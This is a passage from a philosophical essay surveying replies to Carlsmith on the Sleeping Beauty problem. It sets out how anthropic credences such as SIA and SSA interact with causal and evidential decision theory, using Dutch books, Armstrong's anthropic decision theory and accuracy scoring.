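The comparison is persuasive about beliefs with clear evidence. Nobody doubts that the boxes are transparent, so believing otherwise would be a mistake. In Beauty's case, though, philosophers disagree about what the evidence supports. Someone who lets bets decide between 1/3 and 1/2 may think that the other arguments have run out and that betting is a reasonable tie-breaker, rather than that she is giving up a known truth for profit. Carlsmith would disagree that they have run out, since he spends most of the series giving arguments for SIA that don't involve bets. So the comparison works best for someone who already accepts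 those arguments.

### Armstrong's alternative

Others would drop the credences altogether. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, revised a proposal he first posted in 2011. Like Carlsmith, he observes that one can't infer an agent's anthropic rule or her decision theory from her actions. Carlsmith takes this as a reason not to infer beliefs from bets, whereas Armstrong thinks it suggests that probability is the wrong tool for these cases.

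Armstrong goes through the usual grounds for assigning probabilities and argues that they fail here. Long-run frequencies support 1/3 if one counts the awakenings at which Beauty is right and 1/2 if one counts the experiments. Dutch books don't favor SIA or SSA unless one assumes something about how much the copies value each other. The point about Dutch books seems weaker than he suggests, because they also don't favor one coherent prior about the weather over another, and few people conclude from this that they should have no beliefs about rain.

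Armstrong uses three principles in place of anthropic probabilities. The first is that an agent can commit to a later decision if her later self remembers the commitment and has the same preferences. The second is that how agents came to face a decision doesn't matter if the agents, choices, outcomes and probabilities are the same. The third is that agents should decide the same way in any two situations that offer the same possible combinations of decisions with the same value to each agent. This third principle applies to copies who can't choose differently, and Armstrong acknowledges that a causal decision theorist could object that it implicitly relies on evidential reasoning.

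Suppose that at each awakening Beauty can buy a ticket for *x* pounds that pays 1 pound if the coin landed tails. If she cares about the total, she reasons on Sunday that she will lose *x* once on heads and gain 1 − *x* twice on tails:

1/2 × (−*x*) + 1/2 × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2

She should therefore buy at any price below 2/3. If she cares about the average result per awakening, the second gain on tails adds nothing:

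1/2 × (−*x*) + 1/2 × (1 − *x*) = 1/2 − *x*

Now she should buy only at prices below 1/2. The first policy looks like a thirder's and the second like a halfer's, but both calculations use only the probability of a fair coin.

Selfish agents are harder to place, and Armstrong finds that they can go either way. To show this he uses a variant with two people, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, who are identical except for their names. If the coin lands heads, only one of them comes into existence, with an equal chance for each. If it lands tails, both do. Neither knows which she is. The results from Beauty's side are:

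| World and prior probability | Total concern | Average concern | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists (1/4) | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, only Snow White exists (1/4) | −*x* | −*x* | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both exist (1/2) | 2 − 2*x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
| Buys at any price below | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

A physically selfish Beauty cares only about the person with her body, so a loss to Snow White in a world without Beauty does not matter to her. A psychologically selfish Beauty counts whoever has her mind in the heads world as herself, but still ignores the other woman on tails. Armstrong suspects that selfishness is not a stable concept. Even without anthropic credences, the dispute between 1/2 and 1/3 remains, now as a dispute about which possible people count as oneself. In the last essay of the series, Carlsmith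 similarly predicted that after any such recasting of the problem, one would still wonder whether the answer was 1/2 or 1/3.

Reference classes return in a similar way. If Beauty averages over *N* bystanders as well as her awakenings, she will pay up to 2(1 + *N*)/(4 + 3*N*) for the ticket. This price is 1/2 when there are no bystanders and approaches 2/3 as their number grows. It equals the credence in tails that SSA would give her with the same bystanders in its reference class. The seemingly arbitrary choice of which observers count as evidence has become a choice about whom to care for, which is at least a familiar kind of choice.

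The principles cover identical copies. For agents who differ, Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the combinations of decisions two agents could make, and calls it self-confirming if both agents believing it makes it true. For two identical awakenings, "We will decide alike" is self-confirming, but "We will decide differently" is not, because both would reason from it to the same decision. Anthropic Decision Theory tells an agent to adopt a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, and then to maximise expected utility using non-anthropic probabilities. These are the probabilities an outsider would assign to each world without taking account of existing in any of them. Armstrong describes the theory as the anthropic version of updateless decision theory. It can also handle some worlds with infinitely many observers, where SIA and SSA break down.

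Carlsmith says he has not studied the proposal in detail, but he sees merits in it. It focuses on action, and he finds it a relief to reason from a prior that does not yet include any anthropic update. Still, he prefers to keep credences, values and decision theories separate. He points out that believing a dog exists is different from loving the dog, and that someone who talks only about policies may miss implications that depend on the difference.

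Carlsmith also worries about the prior. We need credences to judge which commitments would have been good, and it is unclear whose credences to use or from what time. The point of view from which we judge the commitments may itself raise anthropic questions. This difficulty is easy to miss in Sleeping Beauty, because the story includes a fair coin and a Sunday on which to think about it, while cosmology has neither. Everything we know about the universe comes from observations made inside it, so to reconstruct an outsider's probabilities we would have to decide which of that evidence to set aside. Armstrong defines the outsider's probabilities, but we can't find them from the definition alone.

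### The exchange under the essay

Two readers objected when Carlsmith posted the essay on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. One suggested that a credence is a score within a model that people construct for some purpose. An altruistic halfer who bets at odds other than 1/2 is puzzling if credences are betting odds, but not if the scoring system was designed for agents who do not care about their copies. She can use the score and adjust for her altruism. The remaining questions are which convention to make standard and when other conventions are more useful. This view preserves Carlsmith's distinction between belief and betting, but gives up the idea that 1/2 or 1/3 could be correct whatever one's purposes. Carlsmith did not reply to this suggestion in the thread.

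The other reader thought fifthing was a strong reason not to separate credences from bets. This reader argued that if SIA gives followers of EDT credences that would be silly to bet with, evidential reasoning must already be part of what makes SIA plausible. The reader also asked what principled reasoning, other than SSA, could give a credence of a half to a follower of EDT who wants to bet at odds of a third.

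Carlsmith replied that his arguments for SIA do not depend on EDT. His examples included the variant in which Beauty wakes on both days however the coin lands, and the principle that a fair coin that has not been tossed should get a credence of 1/2. He repeated that followers of SSA sometimes fifth too, and added that an EDT thirder does not need a credence of 1/2 to bet as she wishes, any more than she needs to think the transparent boxes are opaque.

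The same reader had defended reference classes by comparing them to questions in functional decision theory, which tells agents to choose as though they were setting the output of every process that runs the same decision procedure. An agent who follows this theory may have to ask whether a chimpanzee's decisions are correlated with her own, and the reader saw little difference between that and asking whether the agent could have been a chimpanzee. Carlsmith considers the correlation question much more meaningful, because it has a more determinate answer and Bayesians ask such questions all the time.

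His reply deals with the charge that SIA presupposes EDT, but it leaves the thirder in an odd position. If she is updateless, she calculates with Sunday's probability of 1/2, and her credence of 1/3 no longer affects any of her bets. In the series' last essay, Carlsmith reports an analogy from the researcher Carl Shulman, who compared such a person to a Democrat who opposes every Democratic policy. Carlsmith concedes that the criticism may be right. But he had not yet decided to be updateless, and many of his readers never will be. They can still wonder whether the universe is infinite or humanity will soon die out, and telling them that the question disappears on assumptions they reject would not help.

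Carlsmith discusses betting more cautiously in his thesis. He keeps the example and the separation of belief from betting, but says only that he is "not sure" we need to enter into these complications to know what to believe. This discussion omits the objection about expecting for two, the transparent boxes, and the passage on Armstrong. He therefore no longer explains how an EDT thirder can avoid fifthing, though he notes in a footnote that she would bet differently if she chose her policy by what she believed on Sunday.

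## Replies and later results, 2021 to 2026

Carlsmith had suggested that an EDT thirder could keep her credence of 1/3 and bet according to the policy she would have chosen on Sunday. Paul Christiano went further in October 2021, after a conversation with Carlsmith and the researcher Katja Grace. He argued that someone who follows EDT should not update on her observations before deciding what to do.

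### The calculator

In Christiano's example, which involves no sleep or amnesia, you have a credence of 1/2 in a mathematical statement. You check it on a calculator that is right 99 per cent of the time and get the answer "true". Christiano thinks you should clearly bet as if you were 99 per cent sure.

Suppose, however, that the universe is so large that it contains *N* copies of you, each with her own calculator. Everyone whose calculator shows "true" can take a bet that wins 1 dollar if the statement is true and loses *L* dollars if it is false. They will all choose alike, and you care about their total winnings. If the statement is true, 0.99*N* copies see "true". If it is false, only 0.01*N* do. If you update to 0.99 and then apply EDT, you expect the copies to gain

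0.99 × 0.99*N* − 0.01 × 0.01*N* × *L*

This is positive for any *L* below 9,801, so you bet as if you were about 99.99 per cent sure. If you put the original 1/2 into the calculation instead, the expected gain is

1/2 × 0.99*N* − 1/2 × 0.01*N* × *L*

Now you break even when *L* is 99, which matches a credence of 99 per cent. At a stake of 1,000 dollars, the updater expects to gain about 0.88*N*, but a policy of accepting loses about 4.5*N* on average when judged before anyone has used a calculator.

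The updater counts the calculator's reliability twice, just as a fifth-er counts the number of awakenings twice. Since *N* is the same whether or not the statement is true, SSA with all the copies in its reference class gives the same credence as SIA. This supports Carlsmith's claim that the problem is not unique to SIA, but also shows that it extends to ordinary evidence. Christiano concludes that EDT should start from prior probabilities. Counting the copies who see each result then replaces updating, and the calculation gives the odds at which you should bet.

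The extreme odds also depend on whose choices you think are correlated with yours. Suppose the copies who see "false" can bet on "false" at the same stakes, and you expect them to trust their calculators if you trust yours. Then 0.99*N* copies win and 0.01*N* lose whether the statement is true or false, and even an updater will risk at most 99 dollars to win 1.

Christiano's remedy corrects the bets, but it leaves out an expectation that Carlsmith wants to keep. If you are about to look up the answer, you will surely expect to find that the calculator was right. If your only credence is still 1/2, you can describe this expectation only as a fact about how you would bet.

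### Updating and accepting the odds

DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, defends updating by SIA, or by SSA with a broad reference class, then following EDT and accepting the betting odds that result. He argues against pragmatism, his name for the view that an updating rule is reasonable only if you use it to choose your actions and those actions pass tests such as avoiding Dutch books.

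Briggs's Dutch book guarantees a loss for an EDT thirder who takes one bet on Sunday and another at each awakening. DiGiovanni replies that it matters whether she can commit on Sunday to a policy for the whole experiment. If she can, she will commit to taking only the first bet and avoid the sure loss. If she can't, she wakes up believing that tails is more likely and that her choice is evidence about the other awakening. She should then take the second bet, because what looked best on Sunday no longer matters to her decision.

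DiGiovanni cites Carlsmith's complaint about people who contort their beliefs to bet a certain way, but is unsure whether Carlsmith would accept this defence. Both keep the credence of 1/3 and disagree only about how Sleeping Beauty should act. Carlsmith would still let her act on Sunday's policy, whereas DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to do so without a prior commitment.

His best argument against pragmatism is that someone unsure whether CDT or EDT is right would have to adjust how far she updates according to how much she trusts each theory. She would also have to adjust for how altruistic she is, since an EDT thirder who cares only about the present awakening does not double count. It would be strange if caring more about her copies gave her a reason to change her mind about how a coin had landed.

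A bet that DiGiovanni adapts from one of Carlsmith's cases shows how much altruism matters. Ten people are in a room, and God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he puts a red jacket on one of them, chosen at random. If it lands tails, he puts one on all ten. Everyone in red can take a bet that pays a prize on heads and loses 1 dollar on tails. Before the toss, each person has a 1/20 chance of winning the prize and a 1/2 chance of losing the dollar, so the prize must be 10 dollars for the bet to break even.

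Under minimal-reference-class SSA, someone who sees a red jacket keeps a credence of 1/2 in heads. If she follows EDT, cares equally about everyone and is sure they will all choose alike, she counts ten losses on tails and correctly demands a prize of $10. If she is selfish, she counts only her own loss and will accept a prize of $5, which loses her 25 cents on average when judged before the toss. A selfish follower of SIA has a credence of 1/11 in heads and correctly demands $10. Updating on the jacket therefore gives a selfish person the better bet, but this altruist does better without updating. An altruist who expects only some of the others to choose as she does will also count too few losses.

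DiGiovanni's position is harder to accept when people can influence how many others share their evidence. Suppose you can give 10 dollars to charity or spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1 per cent chance of winning 100 dollars. You consider buying the ticket and, if you win, donating the money and making a thousand copies of yourself in your present state of mind. Under SIA, winning has a weight of 0.01 × 1,001 = 10.01 and losing has a weight of 0.99. Conditional on adopting this plan, you should be 91 per cent confident of winning, so EDT values the plan at 91 dollars for the charity, although it is worth 1 dollar by the ordinary odds.

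DiGiovanni calls this sort of behaviour "managing the anthropic news" and agrees it is counterintuitive, but thinks it is no worse than what EDT recommends in some puzzles without copies. His reply to Briggs's book doesn't help here, because you are choosing a commitment and the prospect of copies already affects your credence. Someone who followed Carlsmith's suggestion and used the ordinary odds would give the 10 dollars.

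One reader of DiGiovanni's essay argued that agents who can modify themselves will often choose to stop updating in this way, so almost everyone in the far future may descend from agents who stopped. The reader found it odd that almost nobody would then use the correct way to reason. DiGiovanni answered that, unlike those descendants, he is not bound by his predecessors' choices.

### Which combinations bet well

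The Dutch books show that certain combinations of belief and decision theory lead to bad bets, but they don't show when the other combinations lead to good ones. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proved a general result for what he calls additive games. In these games, Beauty's choices never change how often she wakes or what she knows at other awakenings, and her total payout is the sum of a separate amount for each awakening.

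Conitzer shows that a CDT thirder always maximises her expected payout in such a game, as calculated on Sunday. The Sunday calculation weights a payment at an awakening by the probability of the coin result that leads to it. A thirder's credence that she is at that awakening is proportional to the same probability. In the original problem, each of the three awakenings has a weight of 1/2 in the Sunday calculation and 1/3 in the thirder's. Because the two sets of weights differ only by a constant factor, the same act is best under both.

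One of his examples shows how the other combinations can fail. At each awakening, Beauty presses Left or Right. Left pays 3 if the coin landed heads, and Right pays 2 if it landed tails. In a second version, suggested by a reviewer, Left pays 5. The choices are:

| | Left pays 3 | Left pays 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy on Sunday | Right | Left |
| CDT halfer | Left | Left |
| CDT thirder | Right | Left |
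| EDT halfer | Right | Left |
| EDT thirder | Right | Right |

The result does not extend to games in which the awakenings have to coordinate. In one of Conitzer's examples, there is no coin, and Beauty always wakes three times. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice, and $100 if three times. If she follows CDT and assumes her other two choices match each other, she gains $100 by pressing Right now, whether the other two are both Left or both Right. She therefore always presses Right and receives $100, although always pressing Left would have given her $200.

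Conitzer then adds a biased coin. The game is as before with 99 per cent probability, and otherwise Beauty gets 100 dollars for each press of Left. If she has the right credences, she still presses Right and earns 99 dollars on average. If she swaps the two probabilities by mistake, she presses Left and earns 201. Her belief is mistaken even though it earns her more. The example strongly supports Carlsmith's view that good results are an unreliable guide to belief, and it does not depend on any disputed anthropic credence.

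Being able to randomise helps, but does not guarantee a good result under CDT. If Beauty presses Right with probability *p* at each awakening in the game without a coin, her expected payout is 200 + 300*p* − 1,200*p*² + 800*p*³. This peaks at about 221 dollars when *p* is about 0.15. If she expects to follow that policy at her other awakenings, CDT makes her indifferent between the buttons, so she has no reason to change it. But if she expects always to press Right, she has no reason to change that policy either.

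Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, describe the same pattern for a large class of problems with memory loss. A policy is an equilibrium if the agent has no reason to abandon it at any awakening. An ex ante optimal policy, meaning one that is best in expectation when judged before the experiment, is always an equilibrium for an agent who combines CDT with a general form of thirding. The same is true for an agent who combines EDT with a general form of double halving, which corresponds to minimal-reference-class SSA. However, neither combination guarantees that the agent will reach an optimal policy.

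Tewolde and colleagues also show that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no efficient method can find it in every case unless P equals NP. Carlsmith's advice to act on the better policy is easy to follow in Sleeping Beauty, but could be very hard in a complicated problem.

The result for EDT needs further conditions. According to DiGiovanni, a 2024 proof by Caspar Oesterheld and Conitzer assumes that other agents act as you do exactly when they share your epistemic situation, and that you care about their payoffs as much as your own. The selfish person in the red jacket doesn't meet the second condition, and Conitzer had already found a Dutch book that exploits the first.

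### A Dutch book against EDT

In this version Beauty wakes on both days. One fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Conitzer's bookie offers one bet before the experiment and another whenever she wakes in a white or black room:

| | Second coin: grey | Second coin: opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before the experiment | +22 | −20 |
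| Monday's bet | −24 | +9 |
| Tuesday's bet | none | +9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. Halfers and thirders should agree that there is a 2/3 probability that the second coin landed on "opposite", because there are two awakenings in each world and three equally likely ways to be in a white room. Under CDT, the waking bet is worth 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2, so she declines. Under EDT, accepting in a white room is also strong evidence that she accepts in a black one, because the colours are symmetrical. The bet is then worth 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she accepts.

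Her calculation includes the black room in the worlds where she gains from it. Because she sees white, she rules out the world with a black room and a grey one, so her calculation omits the 24 she would lose there by accepting in the black room. The updater with the calculator similarly counts only the copies who see "true".

A follower of EDT could escape the argument by denying that her choice in one room is evidence about her choice in the other. Conitzer replies that a brain examination might have shown that a room's colour does not influence her decisions. He also replaces the two awakenings with two people who share a bank account and reason alike, so the problem does not require memory loss.

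This weakens the case for EDT with minimal-reference-class SSA even in a problem close to the original. Suppose the researchers show Beauty a red card on one day and a blue card on the other, in a random order, and she sleeps through Tuesday's card if the coin landed heads. Whichever colour she sees, the Halfer Rule lowers her credence in heads to 1/3. She still has every reason to think she would make the same choice on both days, so she counts both losses. She therefore demands a prize of 40, which means an irrelevant card has led an EDT halfer to bet as if heads had a probability of 1/5.

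### What the surviving combinations ask you to believe

Minimal-reference-class SSA also has trouble with evidence unrelated to bets. Suppose a million people exist however a fair coin lands. If it lands heads, they all get red jackets; if it lands tails, only one of them, chosen at random, gets one. You see that your jacket is red. SIA, and SSA with everyone in the reference class, make you almost certain of heads, which seems right because you would probably not have a red jacket if the coin had landed tails. Minimal-reference-class SSA leaves you at 1/2, since someone was going to see a red jacket either way.

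A defender can say that chance played no part in who you are, because you were always going to be that person. But the jacket was still assigned at random, and on tails you had only a one-in-a-million chance of getting it. The position is harder to hold if each person has a numbered door. Once you read your number, the rule moves you from 1/2 to near certainty of heads, because on tails the person behind that door would almost certainly not be in red. You know in advance that any number will have this effect, yet under the rule you can't update until you have read it.

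Double halfers who follow CDT also face a Dutch book that requires no bet on Sunday. The bookie offers the first bet at every awakening, before Beauty knows the day, and the second only after she has learned that it is Monday:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's bet, before she knows the day | +10 | −8 |
| Monday's bet, once she knows the day | −11 | +15 |
| Tuesday's bet, before she knows the day | none | −8 |
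| Total | −1 | −1 |

With a credence of 1/2 throughout, she expects to gain 1 from the bet she gets before learning the day and 2 from the one she gets after. Thirders who follow CDT refuse the first kind of bet, and so do double halfers who follow EDT. The Dutch book works because double halfers stay at 1/2 on learning the day instead of conditioning in the ordinary way. People who combine CDT with SIA have the advantage here, because they keep ordinary conditioning and bet well in additive games without assuming anything about which choices are correlated.

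CDT also has difficulties with the usual version of Newcomb's problem, where the box that may hold the million is opaque, because it recommends taking both boxes. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) examine whether beliefs about who or where you are could change this. If the predictor works by simulating you, you might be the simulation, in which case your choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. If your credence in being the simulation is 1/2, CDT favours taking one box by 1/2 × 1,000,000 − 1/2 × 1,000 = 499,500 dollars.

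This is sensible if the predictor really does run simulations, but Cooper and colleagues extend the method to cases where nobody does. In one case, a prisoner named Dorothea must decide whether to testify against her twin, who faces the same decision twice with amnesia in between. Dorothea can model each of her twin's decisions as depending on three simulations of herself. Thirding then gives her a credence of only 1/7 that she is the real Dorothea. Carlsmith's complaint about contorted beliefs seems fair here, since the main reason to accept the 1/7 is that it makes CDT recommend a good policy. The method also fails in some cases where small changes in Dorothea's policy abruptly change her twin's behaviour, because no reasonable beliefs of this kind will work.

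In *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, Zhang (2026) rejects CDT for Beauty's problem and uses Briggs's Dutch book against EDT thirders to argue for 1/2. One reason Zhang gives for rejecting CDT is that on Monday, Tuesday's decision is still in the future, yet CDT ignores it because Beauty's present choice does not affect it.

Conitzer considers how to remove the influence of decision theory and values altogether. Beauty would have to care only about the next few moments and receive an immediate reward, such as chocolate, that depended on nothing she did at other awakenings. Her choices would then reveal her credence. But he doubts that we would learn much from such a case that we could not learn by asking what she should believe.

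### Accuracy in place of money

Calculated on Sunday, Beauty's expected squared error is lowest with a credence of 1/3 in heads if one adds up her errors in each world, and with 1/2 if one averages them within each world. Suppose instead that she wakes with a credence of *p* and asks which credence *q* would have the lowest expected error.

If she follows EDT and adds the errors, she expects to have the same credence at both tails awakenings. She therefore minimises *p*(1 − *q*)² + 2(1 − *p*)*q*², which gives *q* = *p*/(2 − *p*). A halfer would move to 1/3. If she then repeated the calculation with her new credence she would move to 1/5, then to 1/9, and so on towards zero. If she follows CDT, she treats her credence at the other awakening as fixed and counts only the error she can affect now. The four combinations come out as follows:

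| | Errors added | Errors averaged within each world |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Stays at *p* | Moves from 1/3 to 1/2, or from 1/2 to 2/3 |
| EDT | Moves from 1/2 to 1/3, or from 1/3 to 1/5 | Stays at *p* |

The stable combinations are the ones Briggs recommends, but they are stable for both halfers and thirders. A Beauty who scores herself in the recommended way when she wakes therefore has no reason to change her credence, whether it is 1/2 or 1/3. Accuracy can favor one credence over the other only if she judges her beliefs from Sunday's point of view, and DiGiovanni and his opponents disagree about whether she should still do that after waking.
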